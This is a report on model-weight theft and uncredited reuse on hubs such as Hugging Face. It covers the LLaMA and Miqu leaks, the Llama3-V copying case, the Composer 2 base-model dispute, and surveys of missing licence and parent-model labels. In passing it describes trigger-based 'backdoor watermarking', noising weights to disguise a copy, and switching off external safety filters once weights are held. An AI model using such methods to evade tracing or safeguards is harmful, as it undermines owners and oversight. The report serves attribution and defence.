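# Protecting AI model weights from theft and uncredited reuse on model hubs and leaderboards

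## How models are shared, and what an owner can lose

Model weights are the numbers that training sets in an AI model. They hold nearly everything the model has learned, while the program that runs them is usually short and often public. Developers save the weights as a checkpoint, a file (or set of files, for a large model) that records them at one point in training or at release. Many developers then post checkpoints on model hubs, where other people can download them, and enter them in leaderboards, which rank models publicly by test score. Protecting weights in this setting means both preventing others from obtaining unreleased weights and getting people who build on released weights to acknowledge it and follow the licence.

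### Why copying is easy

A checkpoint is an ordinary file, so a copy is identical to the original. Anyone who has a copy can run and change the model without the developer's help. Copying costs almost nothing compared with training. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace language models, cites a reported cost of more than $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. A model with 28 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 56 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive and downloads in about 75 minutes over a 100-megabit connection.

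When someone copies a checkpoint, the owner still has a working original and may learn of the copy only when it appears under another name.

The owner also cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and users were downloading them from the hub Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. A developer can make a model harder to get by no longer offering it, but has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Casper and colleagues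 are mainly worried about misuse, but the same limit applies to an owner who wants credit or payment.

### What a model hub stores

Hugging Face runs the main hub for open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), said in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that it had more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026.

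On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, December 4, 2026) reports that the companies still expect to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators clear the deal. The US Justice Department is investigating whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has promised that the platform will stay open to every model builder. The sale matters to owners of weights because the hub's operator sets the access controls and handles complaints about copied models.

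Each model on the hub is stored in a repository, a folder with a version history. Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* describes the hub as a collection of git repositories. Git is a tool programmers use to track changes to files. The history can help date an upload, but it cannot show where the files came from before that.

A typical language model repository holds four kinds of file. The weight files take up nearly all the space. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises developers to store weights in the safetensors format rather than Python's older pickle format, which can run hidden code when someone opens the file. A configuration file describes the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, so that a program can rebuild the network and load the weights. The tokenizer splits text into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input. The model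 card is a text file that describes the model and includes labels that the hub reads. Anyone who copies a public repository gets all four and can rewrite the model card in minutes.

Credit on the hub depends largely on two of those labels, the licence and the base model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that uploaders can use the "base_model" field to name the model theirs derives from. The hub then displays this parent on the model's page and lets users search for all models derived from it. It also infers the kind of relationship (fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized version), although the uploader can set this by hand. Because the hub relies on the uploader to declare the parent, someone who wants to hide it can leave the field blank.

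Owners also choose who can download the files. Anyone can download a public model. A private repository stays out of other users' search results, and according to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, people who visit its address get a "not found" error and cannot clone it. For what Hugging Face calls gated models, users must request access. When a collection of models shares one gate, Hugging Face approves requests automatically unless the owner switches to manual review, so by default anyone who agrees to share contact details gets access. Meta is stricter with its Llama models. Users fill in their information and accept the licence, then wait up to a few days for a review, according to Meta's *Hugging Face* download guide. An approved user still gets the same complete copy as anyone who downloads a public model, but the owner has a list of who was given access.

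### How a model changes after someone copies it

Most copying on a hub is legitimate, and hubs exist largely so that people can build on each other's models. A model made from another model's weights is called a derivative. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones arriving every day in the first seven months of 2026. People make derivatives in several ways, and each alters the evidence of where the model came from.

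Fine-tuning is further training on new data, for example medical questions or conversations in Korean. It starts from the existing weights and changes them, usually only slightly, to keep most of what the model can already do. A variant that needs less computing power leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, which the user loads alongside them.

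Merging combines two or more models into one and can be done without training. In the simplest case, two models have the same architecture and the developer averages their corresponding weights. If a weight is w₁ in the first model and w₂ in the second, it becomes a·w₁ + (1 − a)·w₂ in the merged model, where a is between 0 and 1. Both parents count equally when a = 0.5, and the first still contributes when a = 0.1, though much less than the second. Hugging Face's base model field accepts a list because a merged model has more than one parent to credit.

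Pruning removes parts of a model that contribute little. A developer may set individual weights to zero or cut out whole layers, which makes the model smaller and sometimes faster. Cutting layers also changes the shape of the network, so its weights can no longer be compared directly with the original's, position by position.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values but four bits only 16, so a developer going from sixteen bits to four rounds every weight to one of a few levels. This shrinks the 56-gigabyte model above to about 14 gigabytes. The quantized model runs on cheaper hardware and usually behaves much like the original, and users often prefer it. In Hugging Face's October listing, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had 117,000 downloads, while a quantized version from another account, ISTA-DASLab, had 1.38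 million. ISTA-DASLab kept DeepSeek's name in the title, without which many people would have used the model without learning who made it.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, without copying its weights. The student can come to answer like the teacher, though its weights have a separate history. This makes it harder to trace weights, because two models may give similar answers without either being a copy. Developers in the United States and China have accused each other of distilling models through an API, which lets customers' programs send queries to a company's model. *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else of Theft* (Wright, 2026) covers that separate dispute.

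The simplest test for copying is to compare the files' hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from each file. Identical files give identical hashes, and changing a single bit gives a different one. Matching hashes are therefore very strong evidence that two large weight files are the same. A mismatch is very weak evidence against copying, because one step of fine-tuning, or rounding the weights, is enough to cause it.

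To identify an altered copy, investigators need a trait that survives the changes. Liu and colleagues divide these traits into watermarks and fingerprints. A watermark is a secret mark that the owner plants deliberately, such as a trigger, a secret input to which the model gives a prearranged answer. A fingerprint is a trait that nobody planted, such as a pattern that training left in the weights. An owner has to plant a watermark before the model gets out, but an investigator can look for a fingerprint years later. Researchers use the two words inconsistently. Liu and colleagues point out that one group called its trigger method "instructional fingerprinting" while another called the same kind of mechanism "backdoor watermarking". Under Liu and colleagues' definitions, both are watermarks.

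The evidence an investigator can look for depends on their access to the suspect model. With white-box access, they can read its weights, as they can with any publicly posted model. With black-box access, they can only send queries and see the answers, as is usual when the model runs on someone else's server. Liu and colleagues add a grey-box case, in which the investigator sees some limited internal information. They treat the problem as deciding, with a given level of access, whether the suspect model came from the owner's, possibly with alterations. The investigator can miss a real copy (a false miss) or wrongly accuse a developer who copied nothing (a false positive, which Liu and colleagues term a false match).

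### Four kinds of loss

People use "theft" for several different wrongs in this area, and they call for different evidence.

The most obvious loss is exclusive control of private weights. This can happen when someone gets into an account or a server, or when an insider or early customer passes on a checkpoint. Liu and colleagues give the 2024 leak of a model named Miqu on Hugging Face as an example. Companies that sell access to a model have the most at stake, since anyone with the file can run it without paying them. A leak also removes protections that sit outside the weights. Casper and colleagues note that a user with the weights can trivially switch off external filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Academic groups face this loss before they publish, and competition entrants face it while their entries are still private. A hobbyist who posts everything immediately has little to lose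 in this way.

A second kind involves somebody using released weights in ways the licence doesn't allow. They may sell a service built on a model licensed for research only, or pass the files on without the notices that the licence requires. If they openly name the model, nobody needs a fingerprint to identify it, and the dispute is over the licence terms. This is mostly a problem for companies that release weights with commercial restrictions and for academic groups that limit them to research. Hobbyists can choose restrictive licences too, but few are likely to have the money to enforce them.

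Someone can also rename a released model, perhaps after fine-tuning it a little, and present it as original work, as in the Llama3-V case of 2024. The owner keeps the model and may not lose any money, but does lose credit. For academic groups and hobbyists, credit is often most of what they get from a release, because it brings citations, users, and sometimes jobs or funding. A competition entrant can lose a place to a lightly altered copy of their own model. Renaming may also break the licence, but some licences require so little that the copier breaks only the academic custom of naming one's sources.

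The fourth loss comes from a false claim, in which somebody says that they built another person's model or that it derives from theirs. The claimant need not have copied anything. Some claimants lie, and Liu and colleagues list forging an identity signal, along with removing or evading one, among the attacks that a tracing method has to withstand. Others may sincerely believe a false positive from a test. Anyone with a public model can face a false claim, but the harm is probably worst for small groups and competition entrants, who may have kept poor records of their training and can lose a ranking before anybody checks the accusation.

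### What a control can do

A control can prevent copying, reveal it, or support a remedy afterwards, but few controls do all three. A private repository prevents copying while its access rules hold, and is of no use once a checkpoint has leaked. Fingerprints and watermarks can reveal a copy but do not prevent copying. A gate prevents only some downloads, though its record of who accepted which terms may support a later complaint. Signed and dated training records do not stop anyone from taking the weights, but they can help an owner show who had the model first.

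The protection an owner needs depends on what they could lose. Prevention matters most for private weights, because once they leak, no later step reliably removes every copy. If a model is already publicly downloadable, the owner can't prevent copying and has to find misuse and get someone to act on it. To counter a false claim, the owner needs evidence of their own work, preferably from before the dispute began.

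Access controls, detection methods and remedies are also judged by different standards. An access control is judged by whether outsiders have got past it. A detection method is judged by its false positive and false negative rates, measured on models altered the way a copier would alter them. A remedy depends on whether a hub, competition organiser or court will accept the evidence, and a match strong enough to start an investigation may be too weak to justify taking down someone's model.

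## Confirmed cases of leaked and uncredited models

Four well-documented cases of copied models are the easiest to learn from because the party concerned has admitted what happened, so nobody has to rely on a contested test. Meta and the French company Mistral each lost control of weights they had shared with a limited group. In 2024, two students apologised after they and a colleague presented a Chinese team's model as their own. In 2026, the company behind the coding tool Cursor conceded that it had launched a model without naming the model it was built on. Other accusations, including those against Huawei's Pangu models and the Korean company Upstage's Solar models, remain disputed.

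### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on February 24, 2023, under a licence for noncommercial research. Academics, public bodies and industrial laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case who would get them. A week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan. The link led to a torrent, a form of file sharing in which downloaders pass pieces of the file to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly. Someone also filed a request on Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, asking the company to add the torrent.

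The people sharing the model called it LLaMA, so identifying it required no technical test. Meta did not deny the leak. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it said some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it defended sharing the model with researchers. Vice described the leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had reached the public.

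Meta did not name the leaker in that statement or in its later notice to GitHub. It may not have been able to identify the leaker from the files, since a leaked copy looks the same whoever posted it if every approved researcher downloads identical files. An owner who wants to trace a leak has to mark each recipient's copy differently before sending it.

Meta responded with takedown notices, which ask a website to remove material on copyright grounds. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, shared a notice about one user's LLaMA repository and cautioned people against uploading the weights. On March 20 a contractor, OpSec Online, wrote to GitHub on Meta's behalf about llama-dl, a repository with a script for downloading the weights from another site. Meta (2023) identified its property only by name and by a link to the blog post announcing it, with no hash or comparison of files. OpSec's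 representative had reviewed a sample of the repository's forks (copies under other users' accounts) and believed that all or most of them infringed too. Because the repository and its forks numbered more than 100, GitHub accepted this claim and applied the notice to all 403.

One takedown notice covered many repositories, but it could not remove the copies that people were exchanging by torrent. Meta continued to release weights after the leak. In July 2023 it published Llama 2 under a licence that permits many commercial uses, which probably did more than the notices to make the leaked version unimportant.

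### Miqu-70B, January 2024

On or about January 28, 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face without saying whose it was, and an anonymous 4chan user linked to it the same day. According to VentureBeat, people began to suspect that it came from Mistral because the repository listed the same prompt format, the layout used for text sent to a chat model, as Mistral's. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan, wondered publicly whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized".

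The model was also unexpectedly good. The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early community tests, and that on one benchmark it lost only to GPT-4. All this was weak evidence of the model's origin, because anyone fine-tuning a model can adopt another company's prompt format, and a high score doesn't show who trained it.

Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old Mistral model. Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to make the model so that it could start working quickly with a few customers, and it finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, in September 2023. Researchers have since used the weights to test the link to Llama 2 statistically. The leaker's repository credited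 neither Mistral nor Meta as the model's source.

Mensch did not say whether the watermark had helped Mistral identify the customer. The company may have read the mark from the leaked files, or the customer may have admitted to the leak. Miqu is therefore weak evidence that watermarks work in practice, although it is a rare case of an owner confirming that a watermarked model leaked.

Mistral responded more mildly than Meta, which had sent notices. In *Might consider attribution*, a thread on the leaked repository's discussion page, Mensch suggested that the poster give credit. Hugging Face's *Arthur Mensch* profile shows that his account opened the thread, which drew about a hundred comments. One user wondered whether the leaker had quantized the model to remove the watermark. Another replied that Mistral had originally shared a quantized version with its partners, which fits what Mensch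 said.

Other users asked Mistral to publish the original, unrounded weights. One argued that withholding them was pointless because people had already converted the leaked files to 16-bit numbers several times. Conversion cannot recover the precision lost in quantization, but it makes the weights easy to fine-tune. Giving customers only a quantized copy therefore did little to prevent derivatives, although it meant that the best version stayed with Mistral.

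Mistral let the repository stay up, and the converted copies stayed up too. On February 7, BarraHome filed a report, *Ethical issue(s)*, saying one of the copies was stolen from Mistral, then closed it the same day. That copy was still on Hugging Face in November 2024. Mistral had less reason to fight than a small company whose only product had leaked, because the model was old and, as Mensch hinted, better ones were on the way.

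### Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, 2024

The Llama3-V case is about credit for a public model, and it produced much better technical evidence than either leak. On May 29, 2024, Mustafa Aljadery, who studied at the University of Southern California, and two Stanford students, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, announced Llama3-V, a model that takes images as well as text. According to TechNode, the team said that for $500 it could train a model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4V. Users soon noticed that Llama3-V strongly resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest had released through their open-source project, OpenBMB.

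The first evidence came from the models' files. In *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, the Hugging Face user pzc163 found that Llama3-V and MiniCPM had the same structure and, apart from variable names, the same configuration file. Much of Llama3-V's code, including the parts that split images and load data, also looked like MiniCPM's with new formatting and names. The Llama3-V team had credited a different project, LLaVA-UHD, for the architecture, but Llama3-V's implementation differed from LLaVA-UHD in the same ways MiniCPM's did.

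The tokenizer was harder to explain. Llama3-V's tokenizer matched the one in MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, including special tokens that OpenBMB had defined for that model. These tokens are labels that a developer adds to the vocabulary for particular jobs, and another team would have little reason to choose exactly the same set. When pzc163 asked how Llama3-V could have used this tokenizer before OpenBMB released it, an author replied that it came from an earlier model, MiniCPM-V-2. That could not be right, because MiniCPM-V-2's tokenizer file differs from the disputed one in content and size. The disputed tokenizer is also Llama 3's with a few additions, and MiniCPM-V-2 came out before Llama 3.

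The team then deleted pzc163's query from its GitHub page and hid the model on Hugging Face. Yicai Global reports that the team hid the model to fix problems with running it.

All this pointed to copied code and design, but it did not quite prove that anyone had copied the weights, since a team could train its own model with published code. OpenBMB therefore tested the Llama3-V checkpoint directly. Its staff changed the parameter names, loaded the checkpoint into MiniCPM's code with MiniCPM's configuration file, and found that it ran correctly. This showed that the two models had compatible architectures, though such models can still have different weights.

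OpenBMB's best evidence was that Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, an ability OpenBMB had trained into MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 but never announced. The slips carry a rare form of Chinese writing from the Warring States period (475–221 BC). OpenBMB's team had spent months scanning them and labelling the characters by hand, and had not released the data.

OpenBMB then ran 1,000 images of these characters through both models and several other image-and-text models built on Llama 3. For each pair of models, it counted how often their predictions matched exactly. Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 gave the same answer on 87% of the images, and every other pair on none. Llama3-V made 236 errors and MiniCPM 194, with an overlap of 182. If the test used exactly 1,000 images and the overlap counts images that both models got wrong, the results break down like this:

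| | MiniCPM right | MiniCPM wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Llama3-V right** | 752 | 12 |
| **Llama3-V wrong** | 54 | 182 |

If the two models had made their mistakes independently, both would have been wrong on about 46 images (1,000 × 0.236 × 0.194). They were both wrong on four times as many. Some of the excess could come from damaged or unusual characters that any model would find difficult, so the number of shared failures is less conclusive than it looks.

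The wrong answers are more informative. Both models were right on the same 752 images and gave identical answers on about 870 in total, so they gave the same wrong answer on roughly 118.

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared right answers, because any competent model should find the one correct reading of a character, while there are many ways to misread it. Two separately trained models might still confuse the same pair of similar-looking characters, but only if both had learned to read the script, and the other Llama 3 models in the test gave no sign of having done so. Their zero overlap also rules out the innocent explanation that Llama3-V and MiniCPM behaved alike because both used Llama 3 as their language model.

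Nobody outside OpenBMB had the labelled characters, so the chance that Llama3-V would acquire the skill and make the same mistakes without copying was tiny. If OpenBMB had instead tested the models on photographs of cats and dogs, two honest teams could have trained on the same public images and ended up with similar abilities, and even some of the same errors. An investigator has to ask how much more likely a result is if someone copied the model than if nobody did, and on public data the two probabilities may be close.

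Distillation could in principle transfer a skill from one model to another, but the Llama3-V team would have needed suitable images of the slips and a reason to ask about a feature that OpenBMB had not announced. Llama3-V also made the same errors as MiniCPM in a second unannounced feature, operating web pages, where the expected answers followed a scheme that OpenBMB had recently invented for internal use.

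The ability to read the bamboo characters worked as an accidental watermark, or strictly speaking a fingerprint, because OpenBMB had trained the skill for its own sake and not to catch copiers. An image of a slip was the trigger, the reading that both models gave was the response, and the copiers did not know to remove it. Most owners will not have such a convenient test, because it requires a skill that is rare, useless to imitators and learned from private data. They also lose much of the advantage once they publish the data. But if they keep the images secret, outsiders can't repeat the test and have to trust the owner's count. OpenBMB partly addressed this by posting a copy of the Llama3-V checkpoint so that others could at least run it. Several thousand people had downloaded the model before it disappeared and could check that the posted copy was genuine.

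Llama3-V did slightly worse than MiniCPM on the characters. OpenBMB followed instructions from a GitHub user named yangzhizheng1 for adding random noise to MiniCPM's weights, and got a model whose results on the bamboo test were nearly identical to Llama3-V's. Adding a little noise takes almost no effort and changes every hash, while the model keeps most of its abilities. OpenBMB was tentative about this finding, putting a question mark after its remark that Llama3-V resembled a noised version of MiniCPM. The match is consistent with deliberate disguise, but other small changes to the weights might produce similar scores.

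Sharma and Garg accepted that the complaint was right, apologised on X on June 4 and withdrew the model. They admitted failing to check that the work was original, and said Aljadery had written the code while they promoted it. Sharma said they had asked Aljadery for the training code and proof of originality, but had received no response. Nobody publicly explained how the weights had ended up in Llama3-V. Christopher Manning, who directed the Stanford AI Laboratory, said he had known nothing about the project and criticised it as a product of Silicon Valley's "fake it before you make it" culture. OpenBMB got its credit within a week of the launch, but one commenter in pzc163's thread complained that a web search still turned up a thousand pages repeating the Llama3-V team's original claims.

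### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5, 2026

Cursor's Composer 2 is a case of missing credit without theft. Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor, launched Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, as its own coding model. In the launch post, Anysphere gave prices and benchmark scores but did not mention that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The discovery took about a day. A user on X noticed the name of the model Cursor was calling while experimenting with a setting that controls where the program sends requests meant for OpenAI's models. *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5* (Çelebi, 2026) reproduces the post, which shows an identifier ending in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Here "kimi-k2p5" evidently stands for Kimi K2.5 and "rl" for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results on tasks. The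 user concluded that Composer 2 was just Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning added, and advised the company to "at least rename the model ID".

An identifier does not prove which model is running, because engineers sometimes leave old ones in place. Outsiders would have had difficulty checking further, since Cursor had not published Composer 2's weights and they could only query the model. The two companies made further checks unnecessary. On March 20 Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains models, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Willison (2026) reproduces the full statement.

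eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have named Kimi as Composer 2's base from the start. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest.

That figure supports Cursor's view that Composer 2 was more than a renamed Kimi, but it has no bearing on whether Cursor should have credited Kimi, since all of the later training started from Moonshot's weights. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes that training. Cursor compared possible base models on its own tests of coding knowledge and on how efficiently they ran, and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, about 32 billion of them active at a time. It then trained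 the model further on a large body of data, mostly code, and finally used reinforcement learning on simulated programming tasks to update all of the weights. A leftover name still revealed the base model after this training.

It is unclear whether Cursor also broke Kimi's licence. A user in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* pointed out that the licence requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. However, Moonshot did not complain, and a company can agree different terms with a partner. Moonshot's statement means that Cursor cannot reasonably be accused of theft, but it does not excuse Cursor's launch post, because customers were also entitled to know what they were buying.

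Cursor has since named the base openly. Its *Composer* page states that Composer 2.5 uses the same Kimi checkpoint, that 85% of the compute went into Cursor's additional training, and that the company is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Cursor may stop using Kimi before that model is ready, for political reasons. In April, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) announced an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. Faisal's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out such models, citing geopolitical risk rather than credit.

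### What case reports leave out

These four incidents over three years are known because somebody noticed them, and they don't show how many other copies went unnoticed. Hugging Face hosts millions of models, so four cases provide almost no evidence of how common the problem is.

The confirmed cases also overrepresent careless people. The Llama3-V team kept MiniCPM's special tokens, Cursor's engineers left "kimi" in a model's name, and whoever leaked Miqu kept the prompt format and chose a name that hinted at Mistral. Avoiding these mistakes would have taken a few hours' work at most. A copier who replaced the tokenizer, rewrote the code and fine-tuned the model a little more would have been much harder to catch, and such copiers may well exist. Publicity also helped expose these cases, since all four models attracted crowds of curious users within days. Someone who renames an obscure model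 and makes modest claims for it may never face such scrutiny.

Use inside companies is even harder to see. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the findings that the congressional inquiry reported in November. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash said it had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families. Running an open model internally usually requires no public credit, and Bot Mutiny found no allegation that either company had broken the law. The investigators learned these details from company documents, briefings and written answers, which an ordinary model owner has no power to demand.

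The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) warn that a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. The chairmen have reason to stress the danger because they are arguing for limits on Chinese models, but the problem applies to open weights from any country.

Including only cases that someone has admitted biases the sample, because it leaves out developers who copied a model and successfully denied it, and those who were falsely accused. Admitted cases can show that a kind of evidence was once correct, as the bamboo characters were, but not how often the same evidence would implicate an innocent developer.

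## What surveys of model hubs show about missing credit

Several research groups have each collected the public records of hundreds of thousands or millions of Hugging Face models to estimate how often credit is missing beyond the admitted cases. They found that most records list no parent model, and that licence terms often change between a model and its derivatives. The surveys give much less evidence about why, since a blank label looks the same whether the uploader was hiding a source or just skipped a form.

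### How many models name a parent

For *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024) collected the records of 760,460 models in July 2024. Only 15.4% named a base model, and 37.8% gave a licence in the machine-readable field. 83.5% had no declared link to any other model.

The 85% figure does not show how many uploaders hid a parent, because models trained from scratch have none to name. Many uploads are also probably practice work, since 5,660 models in the sample shared the name "ppo-LunarLander-v2". Similarly, a blank licence field does not always mean that a model has no licence. The researchers checked the 100 most downloaded models without a licence label and found a licence elsewhere for 16, usually on a linked GitHub page. Still, some records are certainly incomplete. Eight of the 187 most popular models were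 quantized versions, which must have a parent, and none of the eight declared one.

Naming a parent has since become more common. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29.6% of 1.92 million models did so in August 2025. Software that writes the model card may explain part of the rise. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million models, found wording such as "automatically generated" in the model cards of about 30% of derivatives.

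A completed parent-model field can also be wrong. Stalnaker and colleagues found 675 models that listed themselves as their own parent, and 2,501 declarations that matched no model that they could find. In 16,477 cases the uploader gave the parent's name without its owner, so "roberta-base" could mean Facebook's well-known model or any of 39 others. Deletions also break links. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) identified 33,870 source models, of which 1,612 were no longer on the hub. The removal of one of these, the popular image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, left 3,038 broken references from people who had tried to credit it.

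Derivation chains are often long enough for credit to get lost. Stalnaker and colleagues traced 53,151 chains from an original model to one with no derivatives of its own. The median chain had four models and the longest had 40. A few uploaders in the middle can determine whether most of a model's descendants are traceable to it. Laufer and colleagues mapped the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 18 direct derivatives and 146 descendants in all, but only two of the 18 had descendants themselves. If the uploaders of those two had left the base-model field blank, IBM's model would appear to have only 16 descendants. Owners would also be unable to see much of their models' use, since Horwitz and colleagues found that for half of the models with derivatives, the descendants' combined downloads exceeded the model's own.

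Incomplete records also skew the picture of how people reuse models. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) compares lineages before and after inferring missing labels. Lineages consisting only of fine-tuning rose from 39% to 57% of the total, while those consisting only of quantization fell from 29% to 15%. People who quantize models may be more likely to name the original, often because its name attracts downloads.

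### Licences that change on the way down

Stalnaker and colleagues compared licences across 274,104 parent-child pairs and found a difference in 24%. In 19,435 pairs, the parent had a licence and the child declared none. In another 36,441, about 13% of all pairs, both models had licences but none in common. Laufer and colleagues later found a changed licence in 15% of 320,065 pairs. They seem to have counted only pairs where both models declared a licence, so their result agrees fairly well with the 13% figure.

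Many licences let people add restrictions to a derivative, so a changed licence is not necessarily a breach. Removing restrictions is more suspicious. Stalnaker and colleagues counted 11,001 pairs in which the parent's licence barred commercial use but the child was under Apache 2.0, which allows it. In 1,180 pairs, the parent's licence did not permit derivatives at all.

Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become less restrictive when people upload derivatives of a model. They could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of changes ran in the same direction, broadly from company licences such as Google's Gemma terms to open-source ones. The Gemma terms require anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Uploaders most often replaced these terms with Apache 2.0 or MIT, so the next user would not learn of this requirement from the new licence.

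Meta's Llama 3 licence requires the names of derivative models to begin with "Llama 3", so researchers can check this form of attribution from the name alone. Stalnaker and colleagues found that 14.2% of 3,335 models under this licence had names beginning with "llama3". This probably understates compliance, since names starting with "Llama-3" were apparently not counted because of the hyphen. About 73% had "llama" somewhere in the name, so most of these uploaders were not hiding the source.

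Credit is even scarcer once a model goes into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub for the names of 9,112 popular models and analysed the Python code to confirm that each program loaded the model. They judged that 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application broke the model's licence. The rate fell to 3.2% under the European Commission's table of compatible licences, and to 1.1% under a table from an earlier study. Most of the gap comes from AI-specific licences, which the researchers read as requiring applications to include the original terms. The 35.5% figure is the share of links with mismatched licence labels under that reading, and a later section covers whether such terms are legally binding. Many of these programs may also download the model from the hub when they run, without redistributing any weights.

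Jewitt and colleagues came closer to measuring attribution by looking for licence texts and copyright notices. Among 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences, only 132 (3.2%) included both the full licence and a notice naming the rights holder. The researchers then traced models that had both into applications and found the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). They searched for the notice's exact wording, ignoring capitalisation and punctuation, so they would have missed acknowledgements worded differently. The 3.2% figure is arguably more useful to owners, because downstream users can't preserve a notice that the owner never wrote.

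*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey of licences along the whole supply chain, traced 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset through a model to an application. Where the model had a licence, 24.9% of chains ended in an application with none. This is a share of chains, not of developers, and a popular model can appear in many chains. A small text-comparison model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, lists 21 training datasets and appears in 1,656 applications, so it could account for nearly 35,000 chains, or 15% of the total. The sample also leaves out the 93% of models that declare no training data.

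### An example of credit disappearing

Suppose a university releases a base model called Heron under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit. A law firm fine-tunes it into Heron-Law, names Heron as the parent and keeps the licence. A hobbyist then averages Heron-Law with a medical fine-tune, Heron-Med, and uploads the result as Quill, with an MIT licence and no declared parent. A developer builds an application on Quill and also releases it under the MIT licence.

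The average can be written out as

Quill = ½ Heron-Law + ½ Heron-Med = Heron + ½ (Heron-Law − Heron) + ½ (Heron-Med − Heron).

Quill therefore contains half of each fine-tune's changes and all of the university's original weights. The application depends completely on Heron, but its developer can't tell that from Quill's page.

A survey based on declared links would find nothing wrong here. Heron-Law has the same licence as its parent, the application has the same licence as Quill, and Quill looks like an original model. If the hobbyist had named both parents but still chosen MIT, the survey would have recorded two licence changes. Counts of licence conflicts therefore include only models whose makers named a parent, and they probably miss the worst cases.

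Even careful uploaders can leave users unsure which licence terms apply. Stalnaker and colleagues traced by hand one merge that combined a Mistral model under Apache 2.0 with a fine-tune that barred commercial use. The uploader listed both licences, but the hub gives uploaders no way to say whether both apply or users may choose one. A user who chose Apache 2.0 would accidentally drop the ban on commercial use.

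### Rebuilding the family tree from the weights

When the labels are missing, researchers can try to infer parents from the weights. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, begin by measuring how far apart each pair of models is:

d(u, v) = (1/L) · Σ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖,

where uₗ and vₗ are the weights of layer l in the two models and L is the number of layers. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so parents and children are close together. In a test family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between models on the true tree.

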